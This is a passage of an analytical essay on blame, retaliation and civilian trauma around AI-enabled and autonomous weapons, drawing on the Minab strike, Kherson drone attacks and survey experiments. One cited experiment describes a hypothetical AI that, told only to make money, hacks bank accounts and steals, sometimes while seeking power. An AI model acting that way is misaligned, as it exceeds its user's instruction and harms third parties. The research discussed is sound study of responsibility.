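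The failures in the data are better documented, though mostly through leaks. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) listed them in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the head of Central Command. According to press reports they cite, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a software tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. People reviewed the site several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

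Commanders also had a last chance to catch the mistake. Cohen's sources said that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is right, people overrode a correct warning from the machines, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification of an airliner.

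Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that the American commander told Congress in May that the inquiry was nearly finished. He said it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Investigators had already submitted a report in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July. The military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. No official findings appear to have come out since.

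Nobody in the administration seems to have used AI as an excuse, although critics had already blamed it. Officials who spoke anonymously blamed ordinary human error, and Trump blamed Iran, possibly because blaming Maven would have cast doubt on a system that commanders were relying on for thousands of other strikes. Governments therefore do not necessarily blame the machine, particularly when they want to keep using it.

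### Whom people blame in experiments

Researchers have tested how people divide blame between a person and a machine, mostly using stories unrelated to war. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and steals money. Participants rated the AI and its user separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

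In the first study, with 50 participants, the user had only told the AI to make money, and the hacking was the AI's idea. Blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI had decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 74 | 50 |
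| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Nearly all the change in blame came when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well, in a story where it was seeking power, made almost no further difference. If people judged weapons in the same way, an officer who gave a drone the coordinates of a house would take most of the blame, while one who sent it to search an area and choose its own targets would take much less. This would give an army a bad incentive, because it could protect its officers' reputations by giving them less control.

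However, the user in the story had asked for something innocent, unlike an officer who sends out armed drones. The Russian operators in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a petrol station as their target. People would probably blame them more than a user who wanted a little extra money, even though software worked out the details in both cases. The stories also involved financial losses rather than deaths, and the participants had no connection to the victims.

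When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the greater cause of the harm, even where human and AI had done exactly the same thing in the two versions. When a story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause too. They then saw the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI's part did not change. After a drone strike, a lot of attention to the manufacturer might therefore reduce the pressure on the commander somewhat.

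Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame machines or humans more. Among the studies Carro and Lagnado review, two on self-driving vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human. A study of healthcare found little difference. Stuart and Kneer found in 2021 that a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same farming decision.

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports how people assigned blame in stories where a car controlled by both a human and a machine kills a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more. When both did, people blamed the machine less.

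The bank stories and the car stories may be compatible. The user in Carro and Lagnado's story had no chance to stop the hacking, whereas the driver in a crash with two errors could have prevented the crash. People seem to look for someone who knew enough to act differently. If so, they would heavily blame a sailor who fails to veto a mistaken shot by a Phalanx gun, though he might have had only a second or two to react.

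The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The crew of the USS *John McCain* fits this description. The US Navy initially blamed them, but investigators later found problems with the navigation software.

People can also shift blame onto machines. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had people chat through a messaging app, with AI suggesting replies in some of the conversations. When a conversation went badly, participants held their human partner less responsible if AI had suggested replies. A chat is very different from a drone strike, but this experiment is the closest of these to a real case of scapegoating because participants judged someone they had actually dealt with.

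### Whether anyone is responsible

A responsibility gap exists when no person can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine made the decisive choice. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything that a system able to learn will do. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the victim, and the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame him. The weapon cannot be held responsible either, because no punishment would mean anything to it. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he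 concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Others argue that the commander remains responsible because he chose to use the weapon, just as a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it attacks a child, even though he didn't choose which one. The law of war similarly requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever weapon they use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied this duty to Minab, arguing that those who relied on outdated intelligence failed to take all feasible precautions. A commander who releases a drone without knowing what it will attack could breach the same duty.

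This reply is convincing about who has the duty, but it does not follow that anyone is guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though in some courts recklessness is enough. A commander who had good reason to trust a well-tested weapon may not meet any of these standards. Commanders are also legally responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but this rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one.

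But deadly mistakes often go unpunished even when there is no machine to blame. In August 2021 an American drone crew killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Pentagon admitted the mistake within a month but disciplined nobody. The people who could be blamed for the Minab strike include whoever should have maintained the database, the reviewers who missed the school, the commanders who bypassed the warnings, and the officer who approved the target, whom no one has publicly named. A former Pentagon official also told the Associated Press that the strike resulted from staff cuts under Hegseth, who had shrunk an office that was updating the lists of sites the military must not attack.

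Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people each contribute a little to a harm, and none of them may have done enough to deserve a severe punishment. Autonomous weapons add more people, such as the engineers who trained the software and the officials who approved its use. In most cases this seems a greater practical obstacle to accountability than Sparrow's responsibility gap, because many people share the blame and each can point to the others.

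International law holds a state responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so a state can be responsible for an attack even if none of its officers is guilty. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability. That was much too late to calm a crisis, but a government could offer compensation within days, before it knows which officer or engineer was at fault.

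Blame is hardest to assign when two automated forces fight each other. Whether the fighting escalates or dies out depends on both sides' settings, so each commander could truthfully say that his software would have done little damage against a less aggressive opponent. But each also knew when he switched his software on that he could not predict how the two programs would react to each other. No court appears to have decided whether that makes him reckless.

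## Whether the public would demand retaliation

People who blame a foreign government for an attack may also want their own leaders to retaliate. Pollsters have asked people in many countries what they think of AI weapons, and political scientists have tested how people react to reading about an attack on their own country. The polls are weaker evidence of whether the public would demand retaliation, because someone can dislike a weapon without wanting revenge on the country that used it.

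### Opinion before an attack

In 2018, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. The lower opposition in the Gallup poll doesn't necessarily mean that opinion has softened, because a person may still choose the target of an AI-enabled weapon.

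In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked more detailed questions of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. The survey ran from late January to 2 March 2026, ending two days after the strike on the school in Minab and four months before the one on Zaporizhzhia, so it gives a fair picture of opinion before most people had heard of an autonomous weapon killing civilians.

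Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three do not directly involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others are identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table shows the ratings for finding supply routes and running the defence system, alongside agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

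| Country | Finding supply routes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
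| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system ranked last among the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The last two columns are hard to reconcile. In Spain, for example, people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone, yet rated a machine that does so 4.87 out of 7. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a defensive system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. A drone sent to choose and attack a target in a city would probably have scored lower.

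Many people also had no opinion. In France 28.5% answered "cannot assess" to all six questions, compared with 6.6% in China.

Belief that AI benefits society predicted support better than anything else in the survey. For each extra point on the benefits scale, average support for the six military uses was 0.45 points higher. A two-point difference in that belief therefore predicts a difference of about 0.9 points in support, more than the gap between the average British and Chinese respondents (4.61 and 5.39). Approval of military force in general was the second-strongest predictor, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to average support for the six uses, though it lowered support for the fully autonomous one.

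People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want only their enemies to have it. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey of 2,500 Americans, fits that explanation. Telling some respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised their support for such weapons. Opinions in the Gallup poll also changed when people believed another country was working on them.

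### What a fatal mistake does to support for the weapons

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans whether they preferred a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone for a hypothetical UN-approved military operation against insurgents. The researchers randomly varied how likely each drone was to attack the wrong target and whether the story made military leaders explicitly responsible for civilian deaths.

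Most respondents clearly preferred the remote-controlled drone at first. But when the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, many switched to it. Naming someone who would be responsible had no detectable effect. Respondents seemed to care more about whether the drone would hit the right people than about the responsibility gap, which philosophers have written about at length.

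The same group, joined by Anja Dahlmann, later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues published the results in *Mind over Metal* in 2026. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey.

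Some people's views of autonomous weapons do not depend on accuracy. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify attitudes to these weapons by whether people hold them as moral convictions, and by whether those attitudes concern the weapon itself or its likely effects. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

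A deadly accident would probably change the minds of people in that last group, who preferred autonomous drones for making fewer mistakes. But if the drone belonged to an enemy, the experiment with rival countries suggests they might also want their own army to have more autonomous drones, though neither reaction is a demand for retaliation.

### How people react when one of their own dies

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) is the most useful study on this question. In February 2016, the researchers gave 1,761 Americans recruited online a story about a tense dispute with China over whether American forces may operate in the East China Sea. A fifth read only this background. The others also read about one of four recent incidents, assigned at random. Everyone then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims. The table gives the share willing to use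 military force.

| What respondents read | Willing to use force |
|---|---|
| The background only | 40% |
| A Chinese plane flies dangerously close to an American one, and they almost collide | 46% |
| The same, but the planes collide and the American pilot dies | 58% |
| China deliberately shoots down an American plane, and the pilot dies | 64% |

In the fourth incident, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm. This had no detectable effect on support for fighting, so a pilot's death alone is not enough to raise it. People seem to want to fight only when someone on the other side has done something hostile or reckless.

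In both stories the Chinese pilot made several close passes, and it was only by chance that the planes touched on the third pass in one and just missed in the other. Respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions and military strength from both, so they learned little new about China from the collision. Support for force was still 12 points higher in the collision story than in the near miss.

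The deliberate shootdown raised support by only six points more than the collision did. With about 350 people in each group, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two stories had the same effect. People clearly distinguished the collision from the storm, but it is uncertain whether they distinguished the collision from the deliberate shootdown.

This is discouraging for a government that hopes to calm its neighbour by explaining that its drone malfunctioned. The Zaporizhzhia drone resembled the plane in the collision, because its operators were already doing something dangerous when a navigation failure determined who died. An unarmed drone that drifts across a border on a test flight and falls on a house would lie somewhere between the collision and the storm, but the experiment did not include a story like that.

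Dafoe and colleagues explain their results by reputation and honour. Reputation is a strategic concern, because a country that backs down after losing a pilot may face more challenges later. Honour is the feeling that a country must respond to an injury, whether or not the response does any good. Respondents overall still cared most about avoiding a war that would kill many people. But those who had read about the shootdown or the collision cared more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. The evidence for reputation was weaker than the evidence for honour.

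Military planners have long counted on the public to demand retaliation when soldiers are killed. In 1910, when someone asked the French general Ferdinand Foch what was the smallest British force that would be useful to him, he said that one soldier would be enough, and that he would make sure the man was killed.

Few people in the experiment were willing to accept any risk of war, however high. The shootdown raised that share from 3% to 6%, and the share willing to accept at least a low risk from 42% to 58%. The questions were about standing firm in a dispute, which is not quite the same as taking revenge. The victim was also a military pilot in a contested area. Civilian deaths might well make people angrier, but the experiment did not test this.

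### How the number of deaths matters

Deaths can also turn people against fighting. Research on American wars has found that support falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of American military casualties. In the simplest version,

*S* = *S*₀ − *c* log₁₀ *N*

where *N* is the number of casualties so far, *S*₀ is support after the first one, and *c* is the support lost each time the number grows tenfold. The rise from 10 to 100 casualties therefore costs as much support as the rise from 100 to 1,000. This does not contradict the East China Sea experiment. An opponent's first killing can make people want to fight, and the losses that follow can make them want to stop. A leader who waits a few weeks before deciding may not face weaker demands, though, because under this rule it is the losses in the fighting that wear support down, and a country that has not started fighting has none.

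A high death toll can also make it harder to believe that a strike was an accident. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites an experiment by Traven and colleagues in which Americans tended to assume that a strike that killed many civilians had done so on purpose. If people judge foreign attacks the same way, a government might persuade its neighbour's public that a malfunction killed three people, but not that one killed 150. The number of deaths is weak evidence of intent, because a faulty weapon can also hit a full school.

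Allison and colleagues studied which military strikes by their own country Americans would support. They described strikes to 1,046 adults, randomly and independently varying the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success so that they could estimate how much each feature mattered. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. People had strong preferences about weapons even when the other features were the same. They most preferred cyberattacks, followed by ordinary conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. The list did not include autonomous weapons.

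Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, a summary of the study, adds that many respondents would accept a much lower chance of success if fewer civilians were likely to die. This suggests a public demanding retaliation may be flexible about its form. President Trump's cyberattack on Iran after the loss of the Navy drone in 2019 was the kind of response these respondents preferred. But they were judging hypothetical strikes, and people who have just seen pictures of dead children may be less concerned about sparing civilians on the other side.

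### Anger and fear

After an attack, anger and fear tend to affect people's expectations and policy preferences differently. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment with 973 Americans in the autumn of 2001. News reports and writing exercises made some participants angrier about the attacks of 11 September and others more afraid. The angrier group thought further attacks less likely, planned fewer precautions and was more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas. The frightened group was more supportive of better relations with Muslim countries.

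Huddy, Feldman and colleagues found a similar division in surveys of Americans after the same attacks (*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, 2005). People who thought another attack was likely tended to support military action, but those who felt anxious were less supportive of it.

Attacks by automated weapons could make the public angry or afraid. If a single drone kills a family and a foreign commander is publicly linked to the attack, people have someone to be angry with. Weeks of attacks that nobody can explain or predict might frighten them more. No one seems to know which feeling would be stronger after a machine had chosen the victims.

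Cyberattacks are a useful comparison because they are also unfamiliar and hard to attribute. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel fictional television reports of digital or conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people. The researchers traced that support to anger rather than fear or a sense of threat.

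*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. This restraint may not extend to an autonomous drone strike, because the drone kills with explosives, as other conventional weapons do. The public's response would be harder to predict if an attacker hacked a country's own drones and used them to bomb its cities, since that would be a cyberattack with the effects of an air raid.

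### The cost of backing down

Public anger matters to leaders only if they have to take it into account. Allison and colleagues cite evidence that politicians change their views when they see opinion polls, and that military officers are reluctant to recommend force when the public opposes it.

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. The political scientist James Fearon popularized the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He argued that this damage makes threats more believable, since an opponent knows the leader will suffer for doing nothing, but that it also makes crises harder to end.

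In an experiment for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz told more than 1,000 American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to intervene but did not. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

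Snyder and Borghard examined real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. The Syrian government crossed it a year later, but polls showed that more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them. Obama accepted a deal to remove the weapons instead. He received a lot of criticism for this, but an unpopular war would also have hurt him politically.

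Part of the penalty in such experiments may also come from the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people dislike a leader for threatening force at all, and would not like the leader any better for carrying out the threat.

A leader can also reduce public disapproval by giving a reason for backing down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that Americans punished a president much less for backing down when he said that new information had changed his mind. Evidence of a malfunction is that kind of information, so a president who has promised to answer any attack could say that investigators have found a software fault and the promise does not apply. This should work best if the other government has already admitted the fault, because otherwise he has to argue to his own voters that an enemy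 is innocent.

A leader who made no threat faces no audience costs in the strict sense. But Dafoe and colleagues suggest that an attack can itself create a similar cost, since people may see a failure to respond as backing down. If so, a leader who makes no threats before a crisis is only partly protected from such costs. However, their experiment measured what people wanted the country to do, not whether they would punish a president who refused.

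An automated threat, like the imagined one against Soviet ships in 1962, would not depend on a leader's fear of voters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. Its results led the researchers to take seriously the risk that nuclear-armed states would automate their launches to coerce other countries. With conventional drones, too, automatic retaliation could be over before most citizens had heard of the first attack, so they would be reacting to a war their government was already fighting.

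### Rallying behind the leader

People often support their leader more strongly in an international crisis, which political scientists call the rally effect. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls was 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It rose to 86% within days and 90% later that month. Support can rise even when a leader's decision ends in failure. John F. Kennedy's approval rose to 83% in 1961 after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which he had authorised.

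These cases are famous because they are unusual. In *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion* (1993), Lian and Oneal examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found that the average change in the president's approval was zero. Even large operations in serious crises with prominent news coverage raised approval by only two or three points. Retaliating therefore usually gives a president little or no boost in popularity.

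A leader can also lose support after an attack. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence pointed to Islamist extremists. Three days later the governing party lost an election that polls had suggested it would win. Many voters thought the government had misled them, but the false accusation may not have been decisive, because the government's support for the war in Iraq was already unpopular.

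In January 2020, public anger in Iran shifted from the United States to Iran's own leaders within about a week. Huge crowds mourned General Qassem Soleimani after an American drone strike killed him, and many called for revenge. On 8 January, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The government denied responsibility for three days, and people protested against their leaders after it admitted that the crew had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile.

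In an automated clash, a defence system could kill the people it is meant to protect, either because its interceptors fall on them or because it mistakes their aircraft for an enemy's and shoots it down. The victims' families may be angrier with their own government than with the enemy, particularly if the government lies to them.

Dafoe and colleagues think the rally effect may also depend on honour. On this view, people unite behind a leader when an attack has humiliated the country, but only as long as he seems to be defending it. That would fit the surge in support for Bush in 2001, but it is their interpretation, and they did not measure approval of the president.

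### Accident or attack

People often make up their minds about an incident before anyone knows what happened. When the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, it was unclear whether Spain was responsible, but many Americans demanded war, and it began within months. In 1964 the Johnson administration used a report of a North Vietnamese attack in the Gulf of Tonkin to win support for a larger part in the Vietnam War, but the attack had never taken place.

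Governments can also reduce public pressure to retaliate. On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, and a Russian attack on Poland could have drawn in the whole of NATO. By the next day, Polish and American leaders had said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Poland's president said that nothing suggested an intentional attack, and talk of a military response quickly faded. It helped that Ukraine, the likely source of the missile, was a friendly country. Polish leaders might have struggled to convince the public that a Russian strike was an accident.

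China's government has sometimes allowed public anger at the United States and sometimes contained it. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three Chinese journalists, state media treated the attack as deliberate and were slow to report President Clinton's apology. The authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing, where crowds threw stones for days. But after the spy-plane collision of 2001, they kept protesters off the streets. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that the government used the 1999 protests to show Washington that giving way would be politically risky, and prevented protests in 2001 to show that it wanted a settlement.

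The East China Sea experiment gives a rough idea of how much a government's account could matter. Support for using force was about 40% when nobody hostile was involved in the pilot's death and 64% when China had killed him on purpose. A government that could convince everyone of either story could therefore turn minority support into a clear majority. In practice it could move opinion much less, because opposition politicians, foreign media and witnesses would all give their own accounts. The experiment also presented each story as fact, whereas people in a crisis have to decide whom to believe.

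### What nobody has tested directly

In the most relevant experiment, respondents would read about a foreign drone killing civilians in their own country. The experiment would vary whether a person or software chose the target, and whether the deaths were intended. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

Some studies come close to measuring public demand for retaliation. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments in the United States on how a weapon's autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. These questions differ from whether people want to punish a foreign country. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, an experiment listed for a conference in April 2026, examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' views of who is morally responsible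 for civilian deaths in AI-enabled warfare.

Judging from existing studies, deaths and signs of hostile or reckless behaviour would probably matter more than whether software chose the target. Autonomy could still have an indirect effect, but its direction is unclear. In the bank-hacking stories, people blamed a user less when the AI had chosen the method, so they might also be less angry with a government whose drone had chosen its own victims. But psychologists have found that people forgive machines' mistakes less readily than human ones. Many might also think it reckless to release such a weapon near a city at all, which would put the attack in the same category as the mid-air collision.

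A survey could measure this fairly cheaply. To reliably detect a six-point difference between two versions of a story, it would need about 1,000 respondents for each version, roughly three times as many as Dafoe and colleagues had in the East China Sea study. Researchers would also have to run it in more than one country, because the governments most likely to face this decision soon are outside the United States.

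## Psychological effects on people within reach of the weapons

Most people who answer such surveys judge an attack from a distance. For people within range of the weapons, an automated clash could mean a few minutes of explosions or months of waiting for the next attack. No published study appears to examine civilians' mental health after an attack by autonomous weapons, so the evidence comes from attacks with bombs, missiles and remotely piloted drones. How autonomy itself would change the effects is conjecture.

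Even with piloted drones, most studies concern the people who fly them and few concern the people underneath, according to *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review. Much of the research on people underneath consists of interviews, which can show what people fear and how they change their lives, but not how many become ill. Finding that out takes a survey of a whole population, usually with a questionnaire that screens for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive a terrible event in nightmares or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge.

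### Threats that people cannot predict or control

In experiments around 1970, the psychologist Jay Weiss gave pairs of rats identical electric shocks. One rat in each pair heard a tone before each shock, while the other heard tones at random. The rats without a useful warning developed far more stomach ulcers. In related experiments, rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel had fewer ulcers than rats that received the same shocks but could not stop them.

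The psychologist Martin Seligman explained that warnings are valuable because they let people relax the rest of the time. If every attack follows a siren, people know they are safe while it is silent, but if attacks come without one, they can never be sure.

People under bombardment have often described losing control over the danger they face, and so have people under drones. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces, some residents tried to regain a little control. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, describes people who stopped using vehicles altogether and others who travelled in fog or at night, hoping the pilots would not see them.

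Autonomous drones might make such precautions harder to choose, because nobody outside the army that launched them knows what the software looks for. But software may behave more consistently than a human pilot. After some weeks, residents might work out that a certain type of drone attacks vans and ignores bicycles, which would give them back some control until the software was next updated.

### Anticipatory anxiety

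Anticipatory anxiety is distress caused by expecting an attack rather than suffering one. A Pakistani psychiatrist used the term to describe his patients from North Waziristan, a region near the Afghan border where the United States was hunting militants with drones. He was one of more than 130 people interviewed for Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012), still the best-known study of civilians in this position.

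The people from Waziristan described sleeping badly, losing their appetite and running indoors when they heard a drone. A taxi driver who had survived a strike on his car said he expected a drone to hit him whether he was driving, farming or playing cards. One mother had never seen a strike, but she shut her eyes and covered her ears whenever a drone flew over.

Researchers heard similar accounts in Kherson more than a decade later. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people from the affected area, who described constant fear that any movement outdoors could be fatal. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) draws on interviews with 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses of attacks. One man had nightmares after a drone injured him and his wife at home. His wife said she would start doing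 something and then stop.

The fear in Kherson comes partly from the fact that the attacks were deliberate. Russian pilots chased people who were plainly civilians, and Telegram channels linked to their units posted the videos, along with maps of a "red zone" in which they promised to destroy any vehicle. The Commission concluded that the main purpose was to spread terror. A single drone malfunction would not come with threats of further attacks, though the people the drone narrowly missed may still expect them.

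### How far to trust the interviews from Pakistan

*Living Under Drones* attracted serious criticism. Its interviewees included 69 people, nearly all men, who had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or lost relatives in one. The researchers could not enter Waziristan, so they met these people in Pakistani cities. The Foundation for Fundamental Rights, which represents drone victims in court, helped arrange most of these meetings, and nine of the 69 were its clients.

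The political scientist Christine Fair set out the objections in *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* (2014). Reprieve, a British charity that opposed the drone programme, had suggested the study, and Fair thought witnesses who relied on campaigners for travel might say what the campaigners wanted to hear. She also argued that it was unjustified to blame the distress of Waziristan's people on drones alone, because they lived among militants who murdered their neighbours and under Pakistani air strikes that far outnumbered the American ones. Finally, she argued that American drones usually fly too high for anyone to hear.

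Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at Reprieve, replied in Good Authority's *Why advocacy-driven reports on drones in Pakistan can be trusted* (2014) that what matters is how low the drones flew, not how low they needed to fly. She quoted David Rohde, an American journalist whom the Taliban had held captive in the area for months, and who had found the buzz of the propellers terrifying. A researcher with the same name as Gibson had worked on the Stanford study as a student.

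Fair is right that these interviews cannot show how common anxiety was, or how much of it drones caused. She is less convincing about the sound, since Rohde's account did not come through a campaign group. Nextgov's *What to make of U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan* (2012) reasonably found serious bias in the report but no reason to discard it. The later accounts from Kherson also make the report more credible, because other investigators heard similar things about a different air force.

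*Offering Mental Health Services in a Conflict Affected Region of Pakistan* uses medical records to describe 928 new patients at a clinic in the north-west in 2012, 86% of them women and girls. Of the male patients, 21% had PTSD. All the patients had come for help, so these figures do not measure the rate of PTSD in the population. The area had also seen drone strikes, army operations and three decades of conflict, so the share of cases due to drones cannot be determined from the records.

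The evidence from Yemen is weaker still. Mwatana and the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Death by Drone* (2017) documents the harm to civilians from nine American strikes between 2012 and 2014, but it is not a health survey. *Future Anxiety Among Young People Affected by War and Armed Conflict* found more anxiety about the future among people who had lived in Yemen during the war than among those who had not, but it did not separate the effects of drones from those of the rest of the war.

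### Sounds that become alarms

A sound that repeatedly comes before an explosion can produce fear by itself. Psychologists call this conditioning. It happens with sirens and aircraft engines as well as drones, and the fear is useful as long as the sound means danger.

In *The Sound of Fear* (2026), the psychiatrist M. Abu-Slaih describes 19 patients in Gaza whom he treated by phone, video and text message. All had panic attacks when they heard a drone, and three children were afraid to look at the sky. About 80% also feared that their phones would explode, after pagers exploded in Lebanon in 2024. Some had seen or heard of ground robots packed with explosives, and avoided automated machines altogether.

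The closest evidence on fear of automated weapons comes from 19 people who were already patients, with no comparison group. The robots involved may not have been autonomous. People seem to have feared them because they moved and exploded, and someone watching from a window could not have known whether a soldier was steering them.

In Kherson, neighbours help each other listen for drones. A woman named Olha told Human Rights Watch that she does not drive out of her garage until her neighbour has listened for them. The sound of drones may continue to affect people after the attacks stop. *Gaza*, a commentary by health professionals, argues that drones overhead during the ceasefire will hinder psychological recovery.

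Many Ukrainians near the front also carry pocket detectors that pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. An autonomous drone that transmits nothing, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, would not set them off. People who had learned to relax when the detector was quiet could no longer do so, and their only warning would be the sound of the drone.

### Constant watchfulness and avoidance

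The UN monitors describe people on the Ukrainian front line as hypervigilant, meaning they constantly scan for danger. A doctor would count this as a symptom in a patient living in peace, but it may save lives in Kherson. Short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 by the end of April 2025, with more than half of these casualties in Kherson region. In August 2025, such drones caused more civilian casualties than any other weapon, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine.

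Watchfulness does people great harm even if no drone hits them. Residents stopped farming and fishing. Buses no longer ran to some villages, and most shops in the worst-affected districts closed or moved. In Waziristan, some parents kept their children home from school to avoid gatherings, and people stayed away from funerals and the elders' meetings that settle disputes. Avoiding others also deprives people of company that would help them cope.

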